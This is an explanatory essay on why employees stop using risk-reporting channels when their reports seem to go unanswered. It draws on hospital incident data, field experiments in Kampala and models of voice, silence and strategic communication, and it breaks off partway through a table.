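# Why staff stop reporting risks when nothing seems to happen, and what AI companies can do about it

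## What risk-reporting channels are and how their decline is measured

A risk-reporting channel is any standing way for staff to pass information about risk to people who can act on it. Hospitals, airports, nuclear regulators, foreign ministries and AI companies all have them, because the people closest to the work often notice problems before the people in charge do. Many of these channels decay as staff use them for a while, see no result, and then report less or report only what is comfortable.

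Suppose an engineer finds that a monitoring script misses some of the failures it should catch. She reports the fault, gets an automatic receipt and hears nothing more. Two months later she finds another fault. Reporting it will take half an hour and might lose her some goodwill, and she has no sign that anyone read the first report. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked employees what they kept from their bosses. A man at an electronics firm described a similar situation. He said that he and all his colleagues knew part of a system did not work as it should, "but nobody in Texas is responding".

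### The kinds of channel

The usual channel is the line manager. Telling a manager takes no paperwork, but the employee has to give bad news in person to someone who influences her pay and her next assignment. A hotline lets her bypass her manager and often lets her withhold her name, but she needs something like an allegation that states who did what, when, and against which rule.

An incident form requires less judgement. Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) have filed reports to a national database since 2003. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) describes the form as mostly drop-down menus for the type of incident, the place and the degree of harm, followed by a free-text box for what happened and what anyone did about it. A hospital safety specialist writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2009) said the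 average report at his own hospital took about 20 minutes, which is a long time for a channel that depends on busy people reporting small things.

In a staff survey, the organisation contacts staff first. Answering takes little effort, but staff can raise only what the questions cover, and nobody can write back to an anonymous respondent. In an internal forecast or prediction market (a market in contracts that pay out if some event happens, so that prices can be read as probabilities), the reporter gives a number but no explanation. For example, an engineer who expects a launch to slip can push down the price of a contract that pays out if the launch is on time, without telling anyone why. But somebody must first think to ask the question and word it so that the outcome will be clear.

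The formal dissent memo takes the most work of any risk-reporting channel. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, for example, lets diplomats write directly to the Secretary of State. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), a strong message contains straightforward analysis, proposes an alternative, and shows that the diplomat has already tried to win the argument through the ordinary policy process. Writing one takes several days on top of the diplomat's regular work, and the reader may well disagree with it.

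### Wrongdoing and disagreement

Some institutions keep reports of misconduct separate from reports of professional disagreement. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) reserves the Dissent Channel for differences over the substance of foreign policy and deals separately with complaints of law-breaking, mismanagement or fraud. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2023), expects staff with a differing technical view to talk to their supervisor first. If that fails, they can submit a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a panel of employees who know the subject. A senior official then replies with a decision and the reasons for it. Allegations of misconduct go to the agency's inspector general. The NRC also has separate procedures for objecting to a draft and objecting to an established position.

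The separation matters because the two sorts of report need different answers. An investigator can check an allegation of fraud against the rules and the records and determine whether it holds up. A researcher who thinks a safety test is too weak to justify releasing an AI model usually can't point to a broken rule. Her colleagues weigh the same data differently, and the person who overrules her may be acting in good faith and may be right. Much reporting of AI risk is like this, so the share of reports that management upholds is a poor measure of whether such a channel works. The reporter can judge only by whether anyone engaged with her argument, and a hotline designed to determine guilt has no obvious way to provide that engagement.

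### Voice, silence, fear and futility

Researchers call speaking up at work "voice", a term from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a group can leave it, or say what should change and try to persuade the others. Tufts University's summary of the book notes that speaking up is often more difficult and stressful than leaving. Hirschman's theory was about customers. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits him with the first formal theory of voice but finds "historical myopia" in scholars who write as though nobody had thought about employees speaking up before 1970.

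*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as any suggestion, concern, opinion or information about a problem that employees volunteer to someone above them. Silence means knowingly withholding it, so a nurse who never noticed a wrong dose has not kept silent about it. Employees who know about a problem and say nothing commonly believe either that reporting it will get them punished or hurt them socially (fear), or that it will change nothing (futility).

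A small interview study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin illustrates both beliefs well. The researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise something they thought important with a boss. Fifteen had withheld doubts about the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, and fourteen had withheld problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. Nine had kept quiet about a disagreement with a policy or decision, and eight about an ethical or fairness issue. More of them had therefore withheld professional criticism than concerns about misconduct, though such criticism may simply come up more often.

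Most of the 40 interviewees gave more than one reason for staying silent. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, nine feared for their job or promotion, and eight worried about harming somebody else (counts converted from percentages). Each reason differs from the next by only one interviewee, so the ranking means little. Still, interviewees answering open questions mentioned futility about as often as fear of retaliation.

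The same person can also hold both beliefs. A woman at a financial services firm knew how her boss had treated someone else who raised an issue, and concluded that "I wouldn't get anywhere and would only lose out". Milliken and colleagues seem unsure how to classify such cases, since their text lists futility among five anticipated bad outcomes while their diagram puts it in a separate box. Their interviewees were also fairly young and were recalling past events, and few of the issues concerned safety. Larger surveys distinguish fear from futility more clearly.

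Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that voice and silence are separate behaviours, and that silence is not just the absence of voice. How much people speak up is more strongly related to whether they think they have impact, and how much they withhold is more strongly related to whether they feel safe. Psych Safety's summary of the paper describes a meta-analysis of 162 papers followed by a six-month panel study. If voice and silence are separate, a count of reports doesn't measure how much staff withhold. For example, an engineer can file ten routine reports and withhold an eleventh that would embarrass her director.

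### Four signs of decay

Decay is a decline in reporting that a fall in risk does not explain. There may be fewer reports or fewer people reporting, or the reports may become less useful or less honest. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

Reports are the easiest thing to count, but the count needs a denominator. Howell and colleagues used reports per 100 hospital admissions and found a median of 5.87 across English hospital trusts in 2011. Raw totals mostly reflect how widely the reporting system has spread. Acute hospitals in England filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013, but no one interprets the increase as a collapse in safety.

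A steady total can hide a shrinking group of reporters. If 50 people file two reports each one year and only ten of them file ten each the next, the total is still 100, but 40 people have stopped reporting. It is therefore better to track the number of distinct reporters and the share of first-time reporters who ever file again. Anonymous channels cannot easily provide either figure. Even basic information about who reports is often missing. In the English database, only 16 percent of reports recorded what type of staff member had filed them.

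The usefulness of reports is harder to measure. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* observes that many reports do little more than remind operators of hazards they already understand but find difficult to avoid. This may mean that reporters have stopped putting in effort, or that management has left the same hazard in place for years, in which case the repetition is useful information. A recipient could track the share of reports that contained something new to him, or the share that led to a change, though the second share may be low because he failed to act.

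Loss of honesty is the hardest to detect. One of Milliken's interviewees, who worked in information systems, called himself a "yes man" after being rebuked for raising a concern about some policies. Such a person still answers the survey, attends the review and gives a forecast when asked, so participation counts stay steady while the answers become less honest. Detecting the change requires a comparison, such as named answers against anonymous ones, forecasts against outcomes, or the severity a reporter chose against the severity an independent reviewer would assign.

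### Why a falling count is ambiguous

The number of reports is the product of three quantities: how many problems occur, what share of them staff notice, and what share of the noticed ones staff report. Suppose 200 problems occur in a year, and staff notice all of them and report half, making 100 reports. If there are 80 reports the next year, problems may have fallen to 160, or there may have been 200 again with staff reporting only 40 percent. If problems fall to 160 but staff report three quarters of them, reports rise to 120 even though the workplace is safer.

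Managers tend to interpret a change in the number of incident reports in whichever way flatters them. The KevinMD writer found that hospitals with rising counts congratulated themselves on their reporting culture, while hospitals with falling counts congratulated themselves on having fewer errors. He concluded that incident reports hold no useful information about the true frequency of errors, which is a fair conclusion about the number of reports alone.

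According to Psych Safety's summary of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational learning, expected in her 1996 study that better-led hospital units would make fewer drug errors. Instead, across eight units, detected errors were more common where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She explained that detected errors depend both on the errors people make and on their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. Eight units is a very small sample, but the pattern fits what the National Academies found in a study of airports, where reports rose at one airport after it trained its staff.

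The English data are much larger and point weakly in the same direction. Howell and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality (a coefficient of −0.01). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month did not predict the reporting rate either, but staff views of how the hospital handled reports did. The rate was higher where staff said they got feedback about changes (0.20) and lower where they said the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Correlations of that size account for only about 4 percent of the variation between hospitals and cannot show which came first. They are enough to support the paper's recommendation that nobody should judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate. The paper's other main finding, that hospitals with more reports face fewer legal claims, is less well supported, because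 in its own regression tables the link with overall reporting is not significant and the link with reported harm is in the opposite direction.

The number of reports to a channel can also fall because staff have started reporting elsewhere. Some early messages in the State Department's Dissent Channel concerned waste and fraud. The Foreign Service Journal describes how the channel's role changed after the department gained an inspector general in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower protections. Any drop in dissent messages over those decades could therefore reflect these changes rather than disillusion among staff.

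### Comparisons that help

The best check on a reporting channel is to find incidents by other means and count how many the channel caught. The inspector general of the US health department has done this twice, by identifying harm to Medicare patients and then tracing whether hospitals knew of it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the systems caught 14 percent of harm events. Its 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed 49 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one also covers surveillance systems other than incident reports. The later figure is based on answers from 154 hospitals about 266 harm events, and Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) adds that it was unclear whether hospitals had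 captured a further 16 percent.

For many of the missed events, hospital staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. More trust in the channel would not have produced those reports, but a wider definition of harm might have.

Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* describes an even wider gap. In a review of 22,589 medical records from hospitals in six countries, searching the records for harm found more than ten times as many events as the incident reports did. The share of events reported may have been low from the start, so a low share alone doesn't show a decline. A share that falls from one year to the next, under the same definitions, is much better evidence of decline than any count of reports. Aviation has long been able to make this sort of comparison because, as the editorial *Incident reporting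 and patient safety* points out, it already had comprehensive accident databases and never needed voluntary reports to measure how often things went wrong.

Where no such record exists, a survey can be a rough substitute. The NHS asks staff whether they have seen an incident in the past month and whether they have reported one, and a widening gap between the two answers would be a warning. Expert disagreement leaves nothing in a patient's file, but an organisation could similarly ask people whether they had a serious concern and whether they raised it. Preferably, someone other than the channel's owner would ask. After a failure, the organisation could also find out who had expected it and whether they had told anyone. Hindsight will inflate the number who say they saw it coming, so dated notes and forecasts are better evidence than recollections.

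## Why an unanswered report makes the next one less likely

The engineer who found a second fault in the monitoring script has to decide whether reporting it is worth half an hour and some goodwill. Let p be the chance, in her own estimation, that someone will act on the report. Let V be the value to her of a fix, c the effort of reporting, and f the retaliation she expects (how likely it is, times how much it would hurt). If V, c and f are all in the same units, such as hours of her time, she reports when

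p × V ≥ c + f

V is the value to her, which may be far below the value to her employer. A failure that costs the company millions may mean only one bad week for her. Her V is then the value of avoiding that week, plus however much she cares about the company and the people the failure might hurt. So even a reporter who has never been ignored will probably report less than the organisation should want.

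Futility is a low p, and fear is a high f. She reports only if pV is at least c + f, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Suppose V = 10, c = 1 and f = 2. She then reports only if p is at least 0.3. If her employer removes every risk of retaliation, that threshold falls to 0.1, but she still keeps quiet if she puts the chance of action at one in twenty. If p is zero, no protection will persuade her to report, because reporting still takes effort. Now suppose f is 12. She would keep quiet even if she were certain the recipient would act, because c + f is 13 and V is only 10. The woman at the financial services firm who expected both to get nowhere and to lose out would need both remedies.

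### Who stops first

A reporter's estimate of p changes with experience. A common way to model this is to give her a Beta distribution, which spreads her belief over all the values p might have. If she starts with Beta(2,2), her estimate is 0.5, and she behaves as though she had already seen management act on two reports and ignore two others. Each unanswered report adds one to the number ignored, so after n of them her estimate is 2/(4 + n). It falls to 0.4 after one unanswered report, 0.33 after two and 0.29 after three.

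With c + f still at 3, a reporter with V = 10 needs a p of at least 0.3, so she stops after three unanswered reports. One with V = 6 needs at least 0.5, so her first report is only just worth making, and she stops if it goes unanswered. One with V = 30 needs only 0.1 and stops after 17 unanswered reports.

Low-stakes reports therefore stop first. Near misses are the obvious example, since nobody was hurt and the reporter gains little from a fix, even though a run of near misses may be the best warning the organisation will get. The manager then sees fewer reports, which are more serious on average, and could easily conclude that staff have learned to filter out trivia. Busy people also stop reporting early, because their c is higher.

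If fear is the main problem, staff may withhold the serious reports rather than the small ones. Serious reports tend to embarrass senior people, so f probably rises with V. Suppose a grave problem has V = 30 and f = 20. With c = 1, an employee would need a p of 0.7 to report it. A newcomer with a p of 0.5 would never do so, though she might still report a loose cable. Because futility discourages small reports, a channel with both problems may be left with the middling ones.

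The experience behind the starting belief also matters a good deal. Someone who has seen management act on 20 reports and ignore 20 has the same p of 0.5 as the newcomer, but at V = 10 she stops only after 27 silences. One visible success raises the number of silences the newcomer will tolerate from three to six.

All of this assumes that the reporter considers only the current report. Someone who thinks further ahead would sometimes keep filing past the break-even point, because another report also tests whether anyone is listening. They would still stop eventually, because after enough silence the test isn't worth half an hour.

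### Why the belief does not correct itself

Someone who stops reporting learns nothing more from her own reports. Suppose the recipient visibly acts on half of all reports, chosen at random. One newcomer in eight will still see no action on any of her first three reports. At V = 10 she will then stop, estimating the chance of visible action at 0.29 when it is really 0.5. A colleague who sees action on all of his first three reports will overestimate that chance at first, but he keeps reporting, and later reports that go unanswered bring his estimate down to about 0.5.

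Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never again sits on a stove, hot or cold. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can appear even if the learner doesn't give up entirely. In one example, learners draw two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero. Those with a positive average then draw ten more, while those with a negative average draw only one more. Ten more draws pull a lucky average back toward zero much more than one draw corrects an unlucky one, so about 59 percent of the final averages are negative. An engineer who cuts back from ten reports a year to one similarly gets little new evidence to correct a bad impression of reporting.

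Even learners who weigh small samples properly can make this error. Denrell examines Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their beliefs are correct on average across the group, but with normally distributed payoffs more than half of them end up below that average, and a minority with high beliefs makes up the difference. The paper is pure theory and does not deal with workplace reporting, but it suggests that most of a workforce can be too pessimistic about a reporting channel without anyone having reasoned badly.

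Staff who believe reporting is pointless could learn otherwise from colleagues whose reports went better, if those colleagues talk about it. Managers may not notice the problem, because an employee who has given up on reporting may look just like one with no complaints. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* similarly describes people who show loyalty only because they are powerless to do anything else.

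### Action that nobody sees

Recipients often act on a report without telling anyone, though this section has so far assumed that unanswered reports were ignored. If the reporter takes silence to mean inaction, she still stops after three reports, even if the recipient fixed every problem she raised.

A reporter who knows that she can't see much of the action taken should lower her estimate more slowly after silence. Let s be the share of actions she sees. The chance of hearing nothing is then 1 − s × p instead of 1 − p. If s is one half, she hears nothing half the time even when the recipient acts on every report, so silence is weaker evidence of neglect. After one unanswered report her estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.47, compared with 0.4 for the simpler reporter. After three it is 0.40, and at V = 10 she carries on until the eighth. If she sees only one action in ten, her estimate after three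 unanswered reports is still 0.48.

The table shows how many unanswered reports each reporter makes before stopping. In the column without fear, f is zero and c stays at 1.

| Value of a fix to the reporter (V) | Every action visible, c + f = 3 | Every action visible, no fear | Half of actions visible, c + f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 30 | 17 | 57 | 35 |

A reporter can be patient in this way only if she knows s, and usually she doesn't. She can estimate only s multiplied by p from silence, so she can't tell whether the recipient is acting without telling her or not acting at all. Sometimes she can check whether the problem was fixed. The engineer, for example, can see whether the monitoring script is still missing failures two months later. But if she had objected to the design of a safety test, the recipient might have spent a week on her argument and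 rejected it for good reasons without her knowing.

### Reports that become less honest

When the recipient of their reports doesn't seem to listen, staff can stop reporting, or they can keep reporting but change what they write. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most economic models of communication assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything. The first assumption is close to the situation of a reporter with a log file that anyone can rerun. A reporter who has only her own judgment that a problem is serious can exaggerate, so her situation is closer to the second.

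*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of that second case. A sender, here the reporter, knows something that a receiver, here the manager, does not. She sends a message, and he chooses an action that affects them both. They want somewhat different actions, the message itself has no effect on either's payoff, and he can neither check it nor commit in advance to a response. Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager wants to spend effort equal to the severity, the reporter wants him to spend 0.1 more than that, and each loses the square of the gap between the actual effort and the effort they want. If he took her numbers at face value, she would report a fault of 0.5 as 0.6. He would learn to subtract 0.1, she would add more, and precise reporting would break down.

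The reporter can still convey roughly how serious a fault is. Crawford and Sobel prove that in any equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing behaviour alone) she in effect reveals only which band her information falls in. With these numbers there are at most two bands, below 0.3 and above it. The manager answers "low" with an effort of 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, so faults of 0.35 and 0.95 get the same label and the same response. If the reporter wanted only 0.01 more effort than he did, seven bands would be possible. If she wanted 0.25 more, he could learn nothing from her. This plausibly explains why so many severity scales end up with everything marked urgent, even when people disagree only modestly about priorities and nobody acts in bad faith.

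Exaggeration also affects which concerns people raise. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) consider an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who may reject them all. He shares her preferences, except that he gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting every project. When that gain is moderate, he slants his advice toward projects that look better to her, even when another would be better for them both. A safety researcher in his position might report a flaw that he can demonstrate clearly and leave out a less clear one that worries him more.

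The man who called himself a "yes man" after a rebuke had learned to agree out of fear, but pay can have the same effect. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the supervisor's judgement determines their evaluation. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can check the employee's answer only against her own estimate or what other employees say, so she rewards answers that are close to those. The employee then does well by finding out what she thinks. An analyst who puts the chance of a serious failure at 8 percent, but has gathered that the boss thinks it is 2 percent, may report 4 percent.

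The assumption that nobody learns the truth is important here. Staff can check a forecast of a launch date once the product launches. It is much harder to tell whether a yearly risk is 8 percent or 2 percent, because in most years nothing happens in either case. This makes risk reporting unusually exposed to the problem.

A post on Overcoming Bias objects that bosses in this model should hide their opinions, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes men usually announce them. The post explains this by saying that bosses have bosses too, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. That sounds right, though the post has no data. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes the model's economics and shows that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports from employees. So conformity is not inevitable,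 but a firm that leaves evaluation to a manager's impressions has not written such a contract.

Filling in forms by rote takes even less thought. Where the organisation requires or counts reports, staff can't reduce c to zero by staying silent, but they can minimise it by ticking the nearest box. Careful writing is useful only if somebody reads it, so as p falls, staff leave out detail first.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, trace the same loss of effort back to the point where people find things out. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of projects that look identical at first. The subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which costs him effort, and the boss learns it with probability E. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss accepts his proposal, because on average it beats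 doing nothing. He therefore works until

(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

where b is his benefit from getting his way and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The more often the boss decides for herself, the less he bothers to find out. If the effort cost is quadratic, and scaled so that a subordinate whom nobody overrules would always investigate, then e is simply 1 − E. A boss who overrules more, with E up from 0.2 to 0.6, halves his effort from 0.8 to 0.4.

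In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may also hold back information that would help his boss investigate, if their aims differ enough that he would do better with her uninformed. He keeps quiet because a better-informed boss is more likely to choose something other than what he prefers, even though nobody would punish him for speaking. They add that anyone who counts how often a boss overrules people must correct for self-censorship, since subordinates don't propose what they know will be rejected. By the same logic, if management never overrules a safety team, the team may have stopped raising concerns it expects management to reject.

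The model fits risk reporting poorly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole find that an overloaded boss encourages initiative, because she has no time to investigate and approves what her staff propose. In most reporting channels, however, a report that the recipient has no time to read leads to no change, so overload lowers p. Their advice that a boss build a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters applies better to risk reporting.

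### When the recipient stops reading

When reports get worse, the recipient has reason to give them less attention. Suppose each report takes him half an hour to read and a useful one is worth two hours of his time. If 30 in 100 are useful, a report is worth 0.6 hours on average and he reads them all. If rote entries and inflated ratings reduce that to 20 in 100, the average falls to 0.4 hours and he stops. From then on p is zero, and the staff who had concluded that nobody reads the reports are now correct. A modest fall in quality can therefore stop him reading reports altogether, and better ones would not change that unless he happened to read some.

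*A Simple Model of Voice* (Banerjee and Somanathan, 2001) models both group members' decisions to report and their leader's response. The leader must choose a policy without knowing which of two states the world is in. For risk reporting, we can call these states "dangerous" and "safe". The members all want the same thing but start with different beliefs about which state is more likely. At most one of them receives a piece of evidence, which in this reading always points to danger. Members can report to the leader, but reporting leaves them worse off, and he cannot pay them for reports or promise how he will respond.

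First suppose that members can suppress evidence but not invent it. If reporting has no cost, everyone at least as worried as the leader passes the evidence on, and only people much less worried withhold it, because they fear he will overreact. When reporting has a cost, fewer people are willing to report, and those who still are tend to be the most worried. Banerjee and Somanathan point out that only the cost relative to the stakes matters in their model, so a high cost has the same effect as an unimportant issue. The ratio (c + f)/V plays the same role in the reporter's decision, so here too small matters go unreported.

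They also work through a case in which the leader fully adopts one of two policies, depending on whether he thinks danger is more likely than not. Evidence that is twice as likely to turn up when there is danger as when there isn't would move a leader who put the chance of danger at 0.4 up to 0.57, and he would change his policy. The same evidence would move a leader at 0.2 only to 0.33, and he would not. If reporting takes any effort or carries any risk, nobody reports to the second leader. Staff can therefore see reporting as futile without any history of unanswered reports, as long as they know how firmly the leader has made up his mind.

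Communication can break down completely if members can invent evidence and the leader cannot tell who is reporting, because worried members then have a motive to claim evidence they don't have. In a large group, the one true report gets lost among the false ones, and the leader learns almost nothing, just as when everyone stays silent. The exception is when the leader is already so worried that no member wants to worry him more.

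Making reporting harder can help by making the reports that do arrive more credible. Someone with real evidence is surer of the danger than a colleague with the same starting belief and no evidence, so she will put up with more to be heard, and a tedious form may deter the colleague but not her. In the reporter's decision rule, though, a higher c can only reduce reporting. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the recipient can check the report. For a reproducible fault in a script, extra paperwork screens out very few invented reports and deters real ones. For anonymous judgements on a contested question in a large company, a little extra effort may add some credibility.

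Banerjee and Somanathan model a group that makes a single decision, so they leave out reputation and learning from past silence. They also leave out the option to leave the group, and they acknowledge these gaps. Their model therefore explains how a reporting channel can be useless from the start, but the explanation for its decline over time has to come from the reporter's changing belief.

### Reasons to report anyway

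Under the decision rule, a person whose p has fallen to zero never reports, but real people sometimes do. A diplomat may spend several days on a dissent memo that the Secretary of State will almost certainly reject. If the chance of success were the only reason to write it, V would have to be enormous.

The model so far leaves out what the reporter gains from the act of reporting itself. If this gain is d, she reports when p × V + d ≥ c + f. She may see reporting as her duty, or as part of being a competent nurse or engineer. At V = 10 and c + f = 3, a d of 2 raises the number of unanswered reports she will tolerate from 3 to 17. With a d of 3, she keeps reporting whatever the recipient does.

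The wish to be on record works a little differently because it depends on a later reader. An engineer who expects an eventual inquiry has a reason to put her warning in writing and date it, even if the current recipient will ignore it. She may have more reason to do so if she is sure it will be ignored, since that makes the failure more likely and her note more valuable. Staff who get no response from management could then file more reports, write them more formally and copy them to more people. Anonymity, which lowers f, removes this motive unless she can later prove that she wrote the report.

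These motives probably vary widely between people and professions. Staff with a strong sense of duty may keep reporting for years to a recipient who does nothing.

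## Experiments and records of repeat reporting

Ideally, an experiment on what people do after being ignored would take people who can all report several times, randomly choose who gets a response, and count each person's later reports. Only one of the experiments below does all of this, and its reporters were Kampala residents who texted the city about rubbish. The others vary something else, such as whether people get a chance to speak at all, or measure something other than later reports.

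### When the recipient responds

The city authority in Kampala, Uganda, uses private companies to collect waste in most areas, and it struggled to find out where they were skipping collections. It had already built a text-message system and a phone app for residents, but these provided little information it could act on. In *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019) describe recruiting residents as reporters and texting them questions about waste in their neighbourhoods, which they could answer for free.

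The first 1,034 reporters joined in November 2015 and received 17 questions over seven weeks. Another 1,905 joined in other neighbourhoods in June 2016. Over eight weeks that July and August, the researchers sent 15 more questions to both groups, 2,866 people in all. They drew lots to decide which neighbourhoods would get a response. Reporters in those neighbourhoods received two to five extra messages a week saying that the city's waste unit had their reports and was using them to plan its work. They also got a phone call about a month in, and the city drew up and carried out weekly plans for their neighbourhoods. Reporters elsewhere heard nothing back, and the city did not see their reports until the eight weeks were over.

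Responding raised the number of valid reports by about 0.36 per person over the 15 questions. Most of the increase came from the people who had joined first. Among them, the share who sent at least one report rose from 17.5 to 26.7 percent, and the average number of reports rose by 0.71, or 79 percent. Among the newcomers, the share who sent at least one report rose from 34.4 to 38.8 percent, but the total number of reports did not clearly rise.

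Buntaine and colleagues had predicted that a response would matter little at first and more later, because people start with a belief about the city and revise it with experience. The decision rule in the last section uses the same reasoning, and the gap between the two groups of neighbourhoods did widen toward the end of the eight weeks. It is less clear that the early recruits reacted more strongly because of their longer experience. They had sent only 493 valid reports in the first round, so at least 541 of the 1,034 had sent none and had no unanswered report of their own to learn from. They also lived in different neighbourhoods from the newcomers and had been recruited months earlier. The lottery shows that responding increased reporting, but not why the early recruits reacted more.

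The messages and calls went to people who had never reported as well as to those who had, so some of the increase may have come from people who started reporting once they heard that reports led to action. If so, an employer should tell the whole staff what came of a report, not only the person who filed it.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the clean-ups. Buntaine and colleagues argue that each needs the other, since residents have little reason to believe a message if nothing changes, and a resident who sees a cleared rubbish heap can't tell whether her report contributed. To check whether the extra messages simply reminded people to reply, they left out all reports that arrived after each week's messages went out, and the results barely changed.

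The extra reports were also worse on average. Staff had to correct or discard more of the reports from neighbourhoods that got responses, and unusable reports had the largest proportional increase. The research team had hired people to turn the texts into weekly summaries for the city. A recipient without such help might fall behind on the extra reports that his good responses brought in, and then stop responding.

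Some people report out of a sense of duty. An experiment by Buntaine and colleagues came close to testing whether an organisation could pick such people instead of responding to everyone. In some neighbourhoods they asked residents or the local council chairperson to nominate reporters, and in some they told reporters that the chairperson would announce their names at a public meeting. Neither method clearly increased reporting compared with recruiting people on the street.

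Buntaine and colleagues describe an earlier Ugandan trial in which encouragement had only a small effect. Messages in which local officials urged people to report bad public services raised the share who ever reported any from about 3.4 to 4.7 percent over six months.

Five weeks after the Kampala reporting ended, the researchers reached 1,584 of the reporters by phone. Those who had received responses trusted the government no more than the others did, and were no more willing to help test another reporting system. An organisation that responds well to reports in one channel should probably not expect staff to trust its other channels as a result.

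More reports do not guarantee a better service. *The Challenges of Using Citizen Reporting to Improve Public Services* describes a later and larger Kampala trial, with 50 reporters in each of 100 neighbourhoods. The reporters sent 23,856 reports in nine months, nearly five each, but the amount of informally dumped waste did not fall.

Records from FixMyStreet, a British website that passes residents' reports of potholes and similar problems to local councils, are consistent with the first Kampala experiment. According to Buntaine and colleagues, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017) found that people who got a response to a report of road damage went on to report more, in both the short and the long term. The finding is more realistic because these people were using an ordinary service, but the councils did not choose at random which reports to respond to. Residents who give an exact location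 and a clear description make repairs easier, and they may also be people who would have reported again anyway. The Kampala lottery removes that problem, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone.

### A refusal compared with silence

Recipients will turn down many reports, often for good reasons, and must then decide whether to tell the reporter. In the simplest version of the decision rule, a refusal should discourage her at least as much as silence, because it removes any hope that the recipient will still act. However, it also shows her that somebody read the report.

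In *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2019) studied organisations that collect suggestions from the public online. Most suggestions got no reply. Newcomers were more likely to submit another idea if the organisation explicitly rejected their first one than if they heard nothing, especially if the rejection came with an explanation.

This is the most direct evidence that a reasoned refusal is better than silence, but it has limits. The organisations chose which ideas to reject openly, and may have taken more care with people who seemed likely to contribute again. The contributors were outsiders who risked nothing by making a suggestion. They may also have learned from a rejection what the organisation wanted to hear. A second idea from the same person is a good sign for a company that wants product suggestions, but a second risk report might mean that the person has moved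 on to safer topics, so it also matters whether later reports are as frank as the first.

The wording of a refusal matters too. *Voice Resilience* (King, Ryan and Van Dyne, 2019) found that after a manager turned down a suggestion, employees were more willing to speak up again if the manager had explained the decision considerately. The paper links this to how safe they felt speaking up. A curt refusal could therefore create fear in someone who had never worried about retaliation.

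An explanation, unlike silence, also gives the reporter something to check, so that she or the recipient can correct a mistake. Suppose the engineer with the faulty monitoring script hears that nobody will fix it because another system catches the same failures. If that is true, she learns that her report mattered less than she thought and can better judge what to report next. If it is false, she can tell the recipient that the other system misses those failures.

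### Whether being heard is enough

Researchers have long disputed whether people value a chance to speak even when it changes nothing. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave students a goal for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who commented too late to change the goal still thought the procedure fairer than those who could not comment, though less fair than those who commented before it was set.

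Folger (1977), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, studied people who received an unfair share of the rewards for their work. How they felt about it depended on the combination of whether they could voice an opinion and whether their share improved. Researchers have since called it the "frustration effect" when people who voice an opinion and see no improvement end up more resentful than people who were never asked.

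Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, found something like the frustration effect in people's behaviour, not only in their feelings. They put 186 students at Chapman University in California into pairs. One student, the "agent", had 12 points worth $1.50 each and could transfer some to the other, the "principal", who received double the amount transferred. One of five rules determined what a transfer cost the agent. Most agents preferred a rule that made small transfers cheap, while the principals' favourite made medium-sized ones cheap.

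Both students privately picked a rule. The principal could then pay a fee of 30 cents or $1.50 to see the agent's choice. After that, he either adopted the agent's rule or imposed his own. Finally, the agent decided how much to transfer. In the experiment, the transfer stood in for the effort an employee puts in for a manager.

| What the principal did | Pairs | Average transfer | Agents who transferred nothing | Principal's average earnings |
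|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked and followed the agent's choice | 21 | $4.57 | 0% | $11.61 |
| Did not ask | 49 | $3.37 | 31% | $9.73 |
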